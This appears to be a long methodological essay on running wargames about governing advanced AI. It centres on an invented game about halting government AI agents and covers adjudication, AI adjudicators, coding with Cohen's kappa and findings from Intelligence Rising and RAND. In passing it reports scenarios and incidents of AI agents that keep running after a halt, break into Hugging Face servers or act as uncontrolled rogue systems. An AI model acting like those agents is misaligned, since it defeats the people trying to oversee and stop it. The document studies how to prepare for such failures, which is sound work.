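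A wildcard can reveal little if no group's first plan relied on the assumption it tests. If the control team plans to announce in the third move that some agents kept running after a halt, it should use the court ruling or the flood, because the fire would spoil that move.

### Scripted and improvised wildcards

A control team can also invent wildcards during play, which lets it test beliefs the designer did not anticipate. Suppose the departments group plans to borrow 200 staff from the tax office. None of the three scripted wildcards affects that plan, but a controller could announce that the tax office needs all its staff for its own emergency.

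Improvised wildcards make runs hard to compare, as improvised premises do. If the control team floods the payments building in one run and announces the court ruling in the next, and only the first group gives up the halt, the difference could be due to the players or to the event. More runs don't necessarily help, because the team chooses each event after watching the players. It may give confident groups harsh surprises and hesitant groups mild ones, so that the events vary with the players. The team also has no written predictions for an improvised wildcard, so almost any reaction can later look like the one it expected.

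As with the premises for the third move, the team can choose among scripted wildcards in a single run and use the same one throughout a series. The choice needs a written rule. For example, the team might use the wildcard that challenges the assumption the largest number of groups relied on in the first move, excluding the assumption planned for the third move, and draw lots if there is a tie. Somebody outside the control team could then check the choice against the groups' answers. If the team improvises anyway, it should record what prompted the event and what it expects each group to do.

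### One decision under four forms of adjudication

Wargame adjudication has alternated between rules and judgement for two centuries. Early Prussian wargames used dice and tables, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) adds that judgement, alone or combined with rules, became more popular as wargaming spread beyond Prussia after its victories in 1866 and 1870.

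Suppose the departments group decides in the first move that clerks will pay all 60,000 people by hand by Friday night. The control team could rule on this in several ways.

| Form of adjudication | How the control team reaches the result | People paid by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Free judgement | An adjudicator who once ran a benefits office expects many files to contain old bank details | 35,000 |
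| Fixed rules | 300 clerks × 60 payments a day × 3 days | 54,000 |
| Rules with adjustment | The rules give 54,000, and the lead adjudicator lowers this by 6,000 because new clerks work more slowly | 48,000 |
| Argued probability with dice | The participants set the chance of success at 40%, and the die roll is a failure | 20,000 |

Argued probabilities come from matrix games, which the American designer Chris Engle published in 1992. Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game, describes the basic skill as saying "This happens, for the following reasons". Here the departments group might argue that its clerks paid everyone by hand until two years ago, that the 60,000 people have already qualified, and that staff will work overtime. The company group might reply that only the agents have the latest bank details.

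Under the short rules in *History of Wargaming Project*, a player rolls two six-sided dice and the action happens on a total of 7 or more, a 58% chance. In a common variant, a referee hears the arguments and sets the number the player needs.

Tom Mouat, who heads a British military wargaming school, often has the participants set the chance that a move succeeds. In the procedure described in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), everyone chooses a probability independently, they all reveal their choices at once, and groups of fewer than about twenty people use the median. In the invented case, one person from each group and an adjudicator might choose 30%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90%. The median is 40%, whereas the very optimistic 90% raises the mean to 48%. A controller then rolls 62 on a 100-sided die. The plan needed 40 or lower, so it fails. The control team had decided beforehand that failure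 would mean 20,000 people were paid.

The spread of the five answers is more useful for elicitation than the die roll. The person who chose 90% may manage a local benefits office and know about a backup list of bank details, or may be a press secretary who has never seen the payment system, so the control team should ask for the reason before rolling. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, recommends asking for a percentage whenever somebody calls an event definite or impossible, and points out that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance.

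Dice keep the control team from choosing the ending it prefers, but some senior players will dislike them. Mouat observes that people associate dice with childish games or confuse risk with gambling. Arguments also take time, and at eight minutes each, five would fill the team's forty minutes. In the halting game, the team could therefore use fixed rules for anything it can count, allow arguments over one or two disputed outcomes in each move, and leave the rest to the lead adjudicator.

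### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Adjudicators ruling on a tank battle can rely on physics and the records of many earlier fights, but no comparable records exist for a government that halts its AI agents. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, argues that on new problems like this, adjudicators become the dominant players in the game rather than its referees. They decide what could happen, choose which possibility does happen and control what each group finds out, although they may know as little about the problem as the players do.

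Adjudicators also often choose the outcome that will lead players towards the sponsor's questions. To do this they have to forecast how the players will react, which is part of what the game is meant to reveal. Downes-Martin asks why the adjudicators' expert advisers are not playing, if they know more than the players do.

There is a good answer for some rulings. A retired benefits manager may know how many payments a clerk can make in a day but be no better than the players at guessing what a prime minister would do. Downes-Martin's argument is strongest for rulings about how people and institutions would react, which are the rulings a game about governing AI mostly needs. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), the published version of the argument, applies it to games that explore new problems, not to those that teach officers about familiar ones.

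Small differences between adjudicators can compound. Suppose a halt works only if the company obeys, the agents stop and the clerks manage the payments. If an adjudicator gives each step an 80% chance, the halt will succeed in 51% of runs (0.8³), but at 60% per step it will succeed in only 22%. Players who watched a halt fail will be more cautious in the next move, and an analyst may then report that experts think halting is too risky, when much of their caution came from the adjudicator. The problem is worse when the facilitators also designed the game, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge was the case with Intelligence Rising.

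Downes-Martin proposes that analysts study the adjudicators as they study the players. He also wants them to focus on why players made their decisions and what reactions they expected. In a 2009 nuclear wargame at the US Naval War College, the analysts compared the message each side meant its actions to send with the message the other side received. They did not study the adjudicators, but he thinks the same method could easily include them. In the halting game, the lead adjudicator could write down, before each announcement, what they expect each group to do next. If the regulator group surprises the adjudicator three times, the analyst learns something about the adjudicator's assumptions as well as the group's.

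The proposal depends on people's beliefs being stable enough to carry over from a game to a real crisis. Downes-Martin cites psychological research on how firmly people hold on to beliefs, but presents this carry-over as a hypothesis.

### Making rulings easier to check

Before play begins, the control team can tell the players who will make the rulings, which method they will use and what counts as a failure. Publishing every figure, such as the 60 payments a clerk can make in a day, would reveal too much, so the team can seal the figures in an envelope and open it at the debrief. The team can also withhold its reasons for rulings until then, because players who hear them during play learn how the adjudicator thinks the world works.

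A log should record every ruling, the facts the adjudicator used, the chance of success, any die roll, the reason for the ruling and the main assumption behind it. Epstein's collection of advice from several wargaming handbooks includes giving written reasons and changing the adjudicator from time to time. The log also protects against carelessness, since an adjudicator who rules on Tuesday that the agents' files are unreliable might otherwise forget this by Thursday and let a group use them.

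Outside adjudicators can also help if they are independent of the sponsor and did not write the emergency procedure. A benefits director from another country would know the work and have no reputation to defend. But outsiders bring their own beliefs, so they need a log too.

The most direct way to check a ruling is to have a second adjudicator make it again. After the game, the organiser gives them the same decision, facts and die roll, but not the first ruling. In the clerks' case, the roll was 62 and the chance of success was 40%, so the plan failed. If the second adjudicator sets the chance at 70%, the same roll is a success. The analyst can then trace how much of the later game followed from the failure. Two adjudicators who agree may have made the same mistake, but if they disagree, the report should not treat the outcome as evidence from the players.

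### AI adjudicators

Some organisers now use AI to speed up rulings. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes how instructors at the college used large language models in Pacific Strategy, a three-day teaching game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The instructors uploaded both teams' written plans, course material and the scenario. The model identified where the plans conflicted, recommended an outcome and drafted a timeline. In large battles, the instructors decided the result and the model estimated the losses. One instructor briefed the teams on the main results immediately, and a detailed report followed within thirty to sixty minutes. The instructors had to remove facts that the model occasionally invented, and they changed some outcomes to suit their teaching aims.

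In this first trial, the instructors did not tell the model how to judge the plans, so it used its own criteria, including the balance between risk and decisiveness and how well the plans used alliances. The instructors noticed that these criteria largely matched the college's curriculum, which is unsurprising because they had loaded the course material into the model and told it to prioritise that material. This may be an advantage in a teaching game. But if the organiser of the halting game loaded the government's emergency procedure into a model, the model might rule that halts go as the procedure describes, even though the game is meant to test that procedure.

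The instructors considered the trial a success, but they did not measure how consistent the model's rulings were. Epstein's October 2026 paper measures this for a different game. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that designs and runs wargames and could profit from wider use of the paper's methods. The study also used the consultancy's own exercise and software.

The exercise was about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, and ran for six turns. A fixed script supplied 42 player actions in each of nine games, making 378 in all. Each action had a stated chance of success and arguments for and against it. Epstein had different adjudicators rule on the same actions with the same rolls of a 20-sided die,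 so any difference in outcome came from the adjudicator.

If the player states a chance of *p*%, the rulebook sets a target of

*T* = (100 − *p*)/5 + 1,

rounding the division to the nearest whole number. The action succeeds if the roll plus a modifier is at least *T*. The modifier is mainly the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, up to 3 either way. In Epstein's example, a player states a 60% chance, which gives a target of 9. The roll is 10 and the modifier is 2, so the total of 12 is a success. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own numbers, chose a target of 12 and no modifier, and the same roll failed.

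Epstein compared the rulebook with single AI models that could adjust the rulebook's numbers, single models that set their own numbers, and a panel of four models whose median odds decided outcomes. When Anthropic's Opus 5 ruled on all the actions again, it changed 2.9% of outcomes if it started from the rulebook and 15.9% if it set its own numbers. For Gemini, the figures were 6.1% and 13.5%. Epstein had expected models that start from a rulebook to vary less, so the main finding is the size of the difference. Replacing one model with the other changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than the models' own inconsistency would explain, but nine games are too few to confirm this effect.

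The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked just the overall success rate would have missed most of these changes.

Epstein had written down four predictions beforehand in internal notes. The first was correct, as the panel's targets followed the players' stated odds less closely than did those of a single model working from the rulebook. The second, that the panel would depend less on any one model, was only partly tested, because removing one of four members is a milder change than replacing a sole adjudicator. The third failed, as wide disagreement within the panel had a correlation of just 0.02 with whether rulings changed. The fourth, that rulings would survive a player's rebuttal, remains untested because scripted players cannot reply.

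The panel members could also have said they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 individual rulings. This is a drawback in a game about assumptions, because the control team needs to know when an adjudicator is guessing.

Some of the exercise's published findings depended on very few rulings. The finding that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games depended on 15 rulings in total. The panel raised the count to nine, and the count changed each time Epstein reran a single model. The finding that the actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first set of rulings and fell to eight in only one repeat. Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind each conclusion, which organisers of games with human adjudicators can do just as easily.

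The study measures consistency, not accuracy. A rulebook gives the same answer every time even when it is wrong, and no human experts ruled on the 378 actions for comparison. The players' script also stayed the same whatever the ruling, so the study could not measure how a different outcome might change later decisions.

For now, human adjudicators should keep control of games like this one. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* also concludes that exploratory games still need human adjudicators, who should have better tools. In the halting game, one such tool could be a model that rules twice on every logged decision after the game, using the same rules and die rolls each time. The organiser could then show a human expert the rulings that differed, along with a random sample of those that matched, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

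## Recording play and extracting the assumptions

By the end of the day, the organiser of the invented halting game has 12 decision sheets, two sets of private answers from each of the 24 players, notes from eight observers and the control team's log. An analyst then has to list the beliefs the decisions depended on and show how each one was identified. The UK government's *ALWF DEWH Booklet*, which describes a framework for wargaming, treats capturing data for later analysis as the main purpose of an analytical game. The organiser therefore has to plan the record-keeping along with the game.

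### What to record during the day

The first private answers are the only evidence of what players thought before their groups influenced them. After that, most of the record comes from the groups. At the Naval War College, each group fills in a move sheet with its actions, its reasons and the outcomes it intends. A game about assumptions also needs a box for the best option the group rejected and why. For example, the departments group might decide to leave the payments software running and note that it rejected a complete halt because "nobody is left who can do this by hand". The decision alone would not have revealed that belief about the clerks.

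The college commonly puts two data collectors in each group, so that each can check what the other considered important. They record the gist of the discussion and its relevance to the game's objectives, not every word. But an unstated assumption may not seem relevant at the time, so observers in the halting game write down players' exact words where they can and put their own comments in a separate column. They also note how each dispute ended, because a lawyer who gives way to a former cabinet minister's status rather than to a good argument may not have changed their mind. It is also useful to record the questions each group asks the control team and the first remarks after a wildcard, before the group has agreed on a response.

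Audio recordings would capture more, but somebody has to transcribe them. In 2026 HMGCC, a British government technology centre, invited proposals for automatic transcription of defence wargames because the work was still slow and manual. Plexal, an innovation company that advertised the project, says large teams follow different conversations at the same time and often produce fragments that others have to clean up and reconcile.

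Players answer the private questions again at the start of the debrief, before anyone discusses the day. In the Naval War College's closing sessions, players type individual answers to the analyst's questions while data collectors take notes on the discussion. The typed answers preserve the views of people who say little. The lead analyst can ask for changes during play if the data are inadequate. For example, if no one in the halting game has written on a sheet by lunchtime who would restart the agents, the analyst can add that question to the next move.

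### What non-attribution does to the record

Brightman and Dewey argue that players need to be able to share ideas, even contradictory ones, without attribution or judgement. But the analyst still has to match each player's first answers to their last ones and to their profession, so the organiser can give players numbers and have one person outside the sponsor's organisation keep the list of names, then destroy it once the players have corrected the findings. In a government game, a lawyer should first check whether freedom of information law could force the list's release. Audio recording makes anonymity harder to protect, because the system Plexal describes would identify individual speakers.

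Removing names from the report may not be enough to keep players anonymous. The halting game has only one aviation safety official, so anyone with the guest list could identify "an aviation official". The report might have to say "a member of the regulator group", but then readers cannot tell how much the speaker knew. This matters most for factual claims. A statement that clerks can still pay people by hand deserves more weight if it comes from the manager of a benefits office than if it comes from a press officer. For such a claim, the organiser can ask the player for permission to name their profession.

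### From a decision to an assumption

The analyst reads all the material and attaches labels, called codes, to passages on the same subject. The Naval War College's analysts write some codes before the game, from relevant literature, and others after reading the data. They may start with dozens of codes, usually reduce them to four to seven categories, and then group the categories into themes.

A theme such as "authority" is too broad to be an assumption, because it could cover both the belief that the regulator may halt the system and the belief that only a minister may. In the halting game, the analyst uses codes to find the relevant passages, then writes each belief as a sentence that could be false.

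When the regulator group ordered the company to stop the agents by ten, it seemed to assume that the order didn't need a minister's agreement, and that the company would obey and could stop them. These are only candidate assumptions, because the group may have doubted one of them and taken the risk. The analyst therefore looks for support in the private answers, the rejected options and the observers' notes.

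The analyst also looks for other reasons for the order. The players may have thought that a regulator's role required giving orders. They wrote their private answers as themselves, before taking on their roles, so if most of the group had privately named the prime minister's office, the role would be the better explanation. The rules may also have contributed, because the question for the first move asked whom each group "informs or instructs", which invites instructions, and forty minutes favours a simple plan over a negotiated one.

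Players are more likely to be bored late in the day. If a group finishes its third sheet in ten minutes and copies half of the second, the repeated orders are weak evidence that its members still believe in them.

Players can also make a move because they want to win, and that move can be mistaken for evidence of what they believe. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries. They avoided war in two versions, but used nuclear weapons after the designers told one country to settle a border dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times, so they could not be sure of the cause. Still, human players may also act on an objective rather than a belief about the world. A remark such as "we can't let the company get away with this" would suggest that the regulator group was playing to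 beat the company.

Analyzing a game with several methods can expose a weak inference. Brightman and Dewey describe a 2011 game about maritime stability whose analysts combined surveys with content analysis, which systematically codes what people say or write, and grounded theory, which builds categories up from the data. But all three methods drew on the same players and the same game, so the scenario could have influenced the results even where the methods agreed.

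### A second coder and Cohen's kappa

A second coder should repeat the work without seeing the first coder's labels. For example, both could read the same 50 passages and decide whether each one relies on the belief that the regulator's order is enough.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

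They agree on 40 passages, or 80%, but two people who assigned labels at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

The first coder said yes to 36% of the passages and the second to 32%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.36 × 0.32, or about 12%, and both would say no to 0.64 × 0.68, or about 44%. Adding the unrounded figures gives an *E* of 0.55, so

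κ = (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Under a common rule of thumb, values between 0.41 and 0.60 are moderate, though these limits are arbitrary. With 50 passages, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.80, which is too narrow because passages from the same conversation are not independent.

Kappa can be very low when a belief is rare. If the coders both said yes to one passage, both said no to 39 and disagreed on the other ten, with each saying yes to five of them, they would agree on 80% of the passages, but kappa would be only 0.05. The analyst should therefore publish the table of the coders' answers along with kappa.

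Disagreements between coders are often more useful than the kappa score. One coder may read "the regulator will deal with it" as reliance on the regulator's powers, and the other as a press officer's way of avoiding the question. The coders can then agree on a clearer definition and test it on new passages, but they should also report the kappa from before that discussion. A high kappa shows only that they apply a label consistently, so the second coder should write a separate list of assumptions in case the first has missed one.

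### Returning the list to the players

The analyst then sends the list to each player separately, so that senior people cannot correct it on everyone's behalf. This should happen within a week or two, while memories are fresh.

If a player says a quotation is wrong, the analyst checks the notes and corrects it. If the player disputes an interpretation, the analyst keeps the original entry and adds the objection. A member of the regulator group might write, "We always knew a minister would have to agree." That could be true, or the player could have learned it during the game and be speaking in hindsight. The player's first private answer may show which is more likely.

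### One entry in the assumption register

An assumption register is a table with one entry for each belief. In one invented entry, the wildcard is a ruling by the highest court that no regulator can give orders to a ministry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition | The regulator's order is enough to halt the system, even if no minister has agreed |
| Who acted on it | The regulator group, which gave the order without contacting a minister, and the prime minister's group, which left the halt to the regulator |
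| Who did not | The company group, which asked for written confirmation from the departments |
| Evidence | Before play, 13 of 24 players named the regulator as having the authority, including five of the six in the regulator group. That group rejected "ask the prime minister first" as too slow |
| Rival explanation | The first question invited groups to instruct somebody |
| What would show that the proposition is false | A legal opinion that the regulator's powers cover companies but not ministries |
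| What would show that the players did not rely on it | A minister's agreement before the order, or convincing debrief answers that they would have given the order even if ministries could ignore it |
| Effect of the wildcard | The regulator group stopped pressing its order and asked the prime minister's office to give one |
| Who supplied it | The players, in private answers and first decisions. The designer had also listed it beforehand, but did not show them the list |
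| Players' corrections | One member of the regulator group says that a minister's agreement was always part of the plan. That player's first private answer named only the regulator |

The register needs one test for whether an assumption is true and another for whether players relied on it, because players can rely on a false assumption. If a lawyer shows that the regulator has no such power, the sponsor has learned that two groups relied on a mistake. The regulator group's reaction to the court ruling is evidence that the group's plan depended on the belief, but the ruling can't settle the legal question because the designer invented it.

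The analyst uses timing to judge whether an assumption came from the players or the designer. When players discuss the regulator's powers after the court ruling, they are responding to the designer's text, so the analyst credits them with a belief about those powers only if earlier evidence shows it. Even that evidence is partly prompted, because asking players who may halt the system suggests that somebody can.

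### When answers change between morning and afternoon

Suppose only five players name the regulator at the end of the day, compared with 13 at the start. Those who changed their answer may have learned something, for example if a lawyer showed them the statute. They may have been persuaded by another player's argument, whether or not it was correct. Or they may have conformed, writing what their group seemed to believe while privately doubting it. They may also have answered as if the game's invented court ruling were real, so both questionnaires should ask about the law as it stands today.

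The analyst can ask players why they changed their answers and check the new answers against the law. If players move to the right answer and cite the statute, they have probably learned something. Repeating the questionnaire a month later would help detect conformity, because players who are no longer with their group have less reason to agree with it. The analyst should also track each player's answers, because a fall from 13 to five could mean that eight players dropped the regulator, or that ten dropped it and two others chose it.

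A comparison group can show how much of the change would have happened without the game. The organiser could recruit 48 people and randomly assign 24 to play and 24 to spend the day reading the same scenario and wildcard alone. If the number of readers who name the regulator falls from 13 to 10, three of the eight changes among players may be due to reading, and the game appears to account for the other five. But with 24 people on each side, chance could easily produce a final difference of five players against ten readers. Players in the same group also influence one another, so they provide less information than 24 independent people would.

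Comparing players with readers cannot show whether opposition between groups mattered or whether any discussion would have had the same effect. That requires a comparison group that discusses the incident in a workshop. Few senior officials will give up a day to join one, and War on the Rocks reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames its writers reviewed lacked sufficient controls. Without a comparison group, the organiser can report that answers changed but cannot attribute the change to the game.

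### Using AI to analyse the record

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, suggest that AI could search notes, surveys, orders and debriefs for patterns, a task analysts now do largely by hand. They also warn that people often accept a model's rulings on combat without question. People could accept a neat list of assumptions from a language model in the same way.

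Some military games already use AI this way. The US Air Force used a platform called WarMatrix in a two-week game that ended in March 2026. Jamison (2026) reports in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* that the platform records key decisions and evidence so that staff can trace how the game developed.

The Naval War College tried AI analysis in Global 21, its largest and most sophisticated wargame so far, which had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (2026) that analysts uploaded game data to MAGE, a system of several AI agents developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute. MAGE helped identify key findings during play. The analysts kept MAGE's findings separate from their own, then compared the two. They also used various language models.

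Compton and colleagues conclude that the tools are improving but cannot yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools could struggle to recognise why a decision mattered, combine information from different sources, and separate important developments from background noise. The authors assessed the tools on the college's secure network, and newer models may do better. But these weaknesses would be serious in a search for assumptions, because the evidence for an unstated belief may consist of one private answer, one rejected option and one question to the control team, all in different files.

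Global 21's analysts also had to work out who had made each decision. Some players acted as "Battle Watch" officers and made tactical choices while the control team was working out results. Several analysts helped to separate these choices from the decisions commanders and their staffs had made during planning. Similarly, if the control team's log of the halting game recorded that the company had complied, a model analysing the game might conclude that the company group believed the company would comply, although the adjudicator had supplied that assumption.

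The analysts in the halting game should finish their own list before they see the model's, as in Global 21. For *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), RAND instead used an internal AI tool to synthesise standardised notes from 26 AGI games, and people then reviewed the results. That saves time, but reviewers who start from a summary are more likely to notice errors in it than omissions. The model should quote the passages that support each assumption it proposes, and a person should check them. The model should also run on a system the organiser controls, because sending candid remarks to an outside company could break the promise of confidentiality.

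The organiser can test the recording and analysis before the game. The Naval War College checks its procedures for both on mock player data. The organiser of the halting game could write mock sheets that depend on an unstated belief, such as that an off switch exists, and see whether the analysts and the model find it. If neither does, the real sheets probably need another question.

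## What games about advanced AI have found

Two groups of researchers have published findings from long series of games about advanced AI. The designers of Intelligence Rising drew theirs from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, and RAND has been reporting on its Day After AGI games since October 2025. Some of what they report came from the players, but the rest was already in the scenario or the rules and is not expert opinion elicited by the games.

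### From free-form role-play to Intelligence Rising

In 2017, three researchers tried out a role-play with almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes how it developed over the next two years, through more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players took roles in governments, companies, campaign groups or international bodies, and could try anything they had time for. They taxed technology companies, poached researchers, spied on rivals and lobbied ministers. A game usually had four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiated, acted in private and in public, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed.

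The facilitator decided the results of players' actions, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. In one Cambridge game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and a universal basic income keeping the population mostly content. Newspaper sources said AGI existed, and their confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Because the facilitator had determined the technical progress as well as the effects of the players' actions, this future partly reflected the facilitator's own assumptions. Avin and colleagues recognised this problem, so in the debrief they revealed whatever had been hidden and asked players to record any disagreement with the rulings.

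The players' own actions can't be read directly as forecasts either. The organisers wanted surprising futures as well as likely ones, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. Unless someone recorded which actions these were, an analyst could easily mistake them for what the player expected.

Avin and colleagues then built a more structured game for eight players in four pairs. Two pairs played the president and defence minister of China and the president and defence secretary of the United States. The other two played the chief executive and head of AI research at Tencent and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Each government and company had a limited supply of AI "talent" to use on research or products, openly or in secret. A technology tree, a chart in which earlier inventions unlock later ones, set the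 possible routes to more advanced AI. Players rolled one die for each unit of talent they put into a project. A running score called "world chaos" tracked global instability, including the harm done when excitement about AI distracts governments from problems such as inequality.

Rules like these can push players towards a race whatever they believed beforehand. In an invented example, a company rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into research, and the project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company with six units has a 67% chance of a breakthrough if it puts them all into research, but only 42% if it moves three to a product. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to see how players behaved under competition. A decision to concentrate on research is therefore weak evidence of how the players think real companies divide their staff.

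Intelligence Rising grew out of this version. Four or more teams represent governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, in conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. The organisers did not select players at random from any profession.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on the experience of three facilitators, who had all helped design the game. Written forms cover 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, the facilitators had to rely more on memory, and a designer who expects AI races to end badly may well remember bad endings best. A separate evaluation of the participants by Lara Mani and colleagues was still forthcoming in 2024. Comparing the two would be useful, since players may have noticed things that the facilitators did not.

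The facilitators report that racing made the simulated world less stable, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, the interests of companies and their governments diverged, and sudden crises could change the course of AI development.

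The racing is the least informative of these patterns, because the game starts with the conditions for a race. The agreements are more informative because no rule required rivals to negotiate a treaty, and international agreements had also come up in the free-form games, which had no technology tree. Players had the same idea under quite different rules, which suggests that they already believed governments would at least try to make a deal over AI. The evidence would be stronger if different people had run the two versions.

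Cybersecurity's importance comes partly from the game's setup and partly from players' beliefs. When talent is scarce and every advance depends on an earlier one, stealing a rival's work is an obvious shortcut. But players who steal, or who spend resources on preventing theft, must also think that a lead in AI can be stolen. This belief matters in RAND's games too, where players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead.

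The designers set out to study conflicts between companies and governments, so such conflicts were bound to appear. One question behind the structured game was how far states would "pick up the tab" for harm caused by their leading companies. Players could reveal their assumptions through how they handled such a conflict, but the fact that one occurred isn't evidence of what they assumed. Crises are also hard to attribute to the players, because the facilitators controlled the state of the world between turns and may have introduced a major crisis themselves or caused it through a ruling.

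The facilitators also noticed that players had trouble portraying people unlike themselves. Avin and colleagues had seen this in the early structured games, where many players had some idea of what an American president cares about but much less idea of what the head of an AI laboratory cares about. Half of the eight roles in those games were at technology companies. Analysts should be especially careful with moves made in such roles, because the player may have no better source than the news.

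Games also get harder to play as they go on, because each new AI capability gives players more options. Avin and colleagues found that the number of options could become overwhelming. The most consequential decisions tend to come late, when players have the most to consider.

### Why no team held back its most advanced AI

The most striking result in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' account is that no team in 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. Players did sometimes pause development before anyone had reached AGI, so they were willing to stop while the danger was still distant.

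It is tempting to conclude that the players thought safety unimportant. A simple model shows that they could have had other reasons. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a team deploys now, and *q* the smaller risk if it first spends time on safety. While it waits, there is a probability *w* that a rival deploys first, with a risk *s*. A team that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should wait when

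*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *q* < *r*.

If *r* is 20%, *q* is 5% and *s* is 25%, the team should wait unless it thinks the rival has more than a 75% chance of deploying first. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than its own, waiting is safer however likely the rival is to overtake it. A team that deploys anyway may believe that its rival is both close and reckless, or that extra time would not make its own system safer, or it may simply want to win.

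Any of these very different assumptions can lead to the same move. Teams may also deploy because they are playing a game. No real lives were at stake, and a team that has spent a day developing a powerful technology will naturally want to see what it does. The facilitators could test these explanations by asking every team, just before it deploys, to write down how likely a rival is to deploy first and how dangerous the rival's system would be. They could then tell half of the teams that all their rivals are at least two years behind. If those teams still deployed at once, fear of a rival is very unlikely to be the reason.

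### What RAND ran and what its notetakers wrote down

RAND's games are shorter and simpler. They use the two-hour version of the Day After procedure, usually with 10 to 16 players. In most of the published games, all the players act as advisers to the US president and a facilitator plays the national security adviser, so the scenario determines what any opponent does.

The table shows the main games for which RAND has described both the premise and the players. An "open-weight" AI model is one that anyone can download and run or change.

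| Games | Runs | Players | What the scenario supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Usually 10 to 16 in each run | China starts a 12-month programme to build AGI, then a US company says it has AGI and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts | A cyberattack by an unknown party turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents |
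| Cyber Surprise | 6 | RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials | A Chinese AI system shuts US intelligence out of Chinese networks, then cyberattacks hit the United States and Taiwan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and subject specialists | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others try to obtain similar weapons |
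| Societal Warfare | 7 | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | China exploits anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure |
| Economic disruption | 26 | Former officials, business and civil society leaders, and policy researchers from the US, Europe and Asia | AI disrupts the economy, in two different scenarios |
| Games for European officials | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each run | Criminals exploit an AI model that the government has backed, then an open-weight rival appears |

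The four groups that played Robot Insurgency differed in seniority, which the number of runs doesn't show. They had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. One group consisted entirely of current or former government principals and staff. Another had one current or former member of government staff, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. When Smith and colleagues report what players in all the exercises wanted, they combine the views of people who had held senior office with those of people who had not.

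In each run, a dedicated notetaker recorded key issues, capabilities the players wanted and playbooks (plans prepared in advance for a particular emergency). The notetaker also recorded needs that the discussion only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the games then compared the notes from different runs. For the economic games and several others, notetakers filled in a standard template, which makes runs easier to compare.

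This procedure partly determines the findings. Nearly every report ends with a list of capabilities and playbooks that the government lacks, because the notetakers were looking for such gaps. Players who thought the existing plans were good enough would have given them less to record. When a report says that players "wanted" a capability, readers also can't always tell whether the players asked for it or an analyst inferred it. Marking requests and inferences separately, as an assumption register does, would help.

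RAND's report on loss of control covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, using five scenarios that range from Cyber Surprise to an energy crisis on the Korean peninsula. One scenario, Business and Civil Society, also appears in the report on economic disruption, so some games may be counted in both. RAND's report on Europe covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026 that were held or set there. The totals from all nine reports add up to 105 games, but the real number is lower if any were counted twice. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that its researchers have run "hundreds" of simulations, so the published findings come from only part of the series.

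Some unpublished games have had very senior players. In May 2026, the Sunnylands retreat in California hosted officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff and leaders of several AI laboratories for three days of discussions with RAND. According to Sunnylands (2026), the programme included a "cyber surprise" exercise.

### Beliefs that came up again and again

The most common belief across the games is that governments cannot judge advanced AI without help from the companies that build it. In Two Moonshots, players did not know whether to believe China's timetable or the American company's claim. In Robot Insurgency, players pointed out that most AI talent works in the private sector, so a government might need to partner with AI laboratories to analyse a rogue system. Players in the economic games wanted the government to evaluate frontier systems itself rather than accept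 companies' reports about their own systems.

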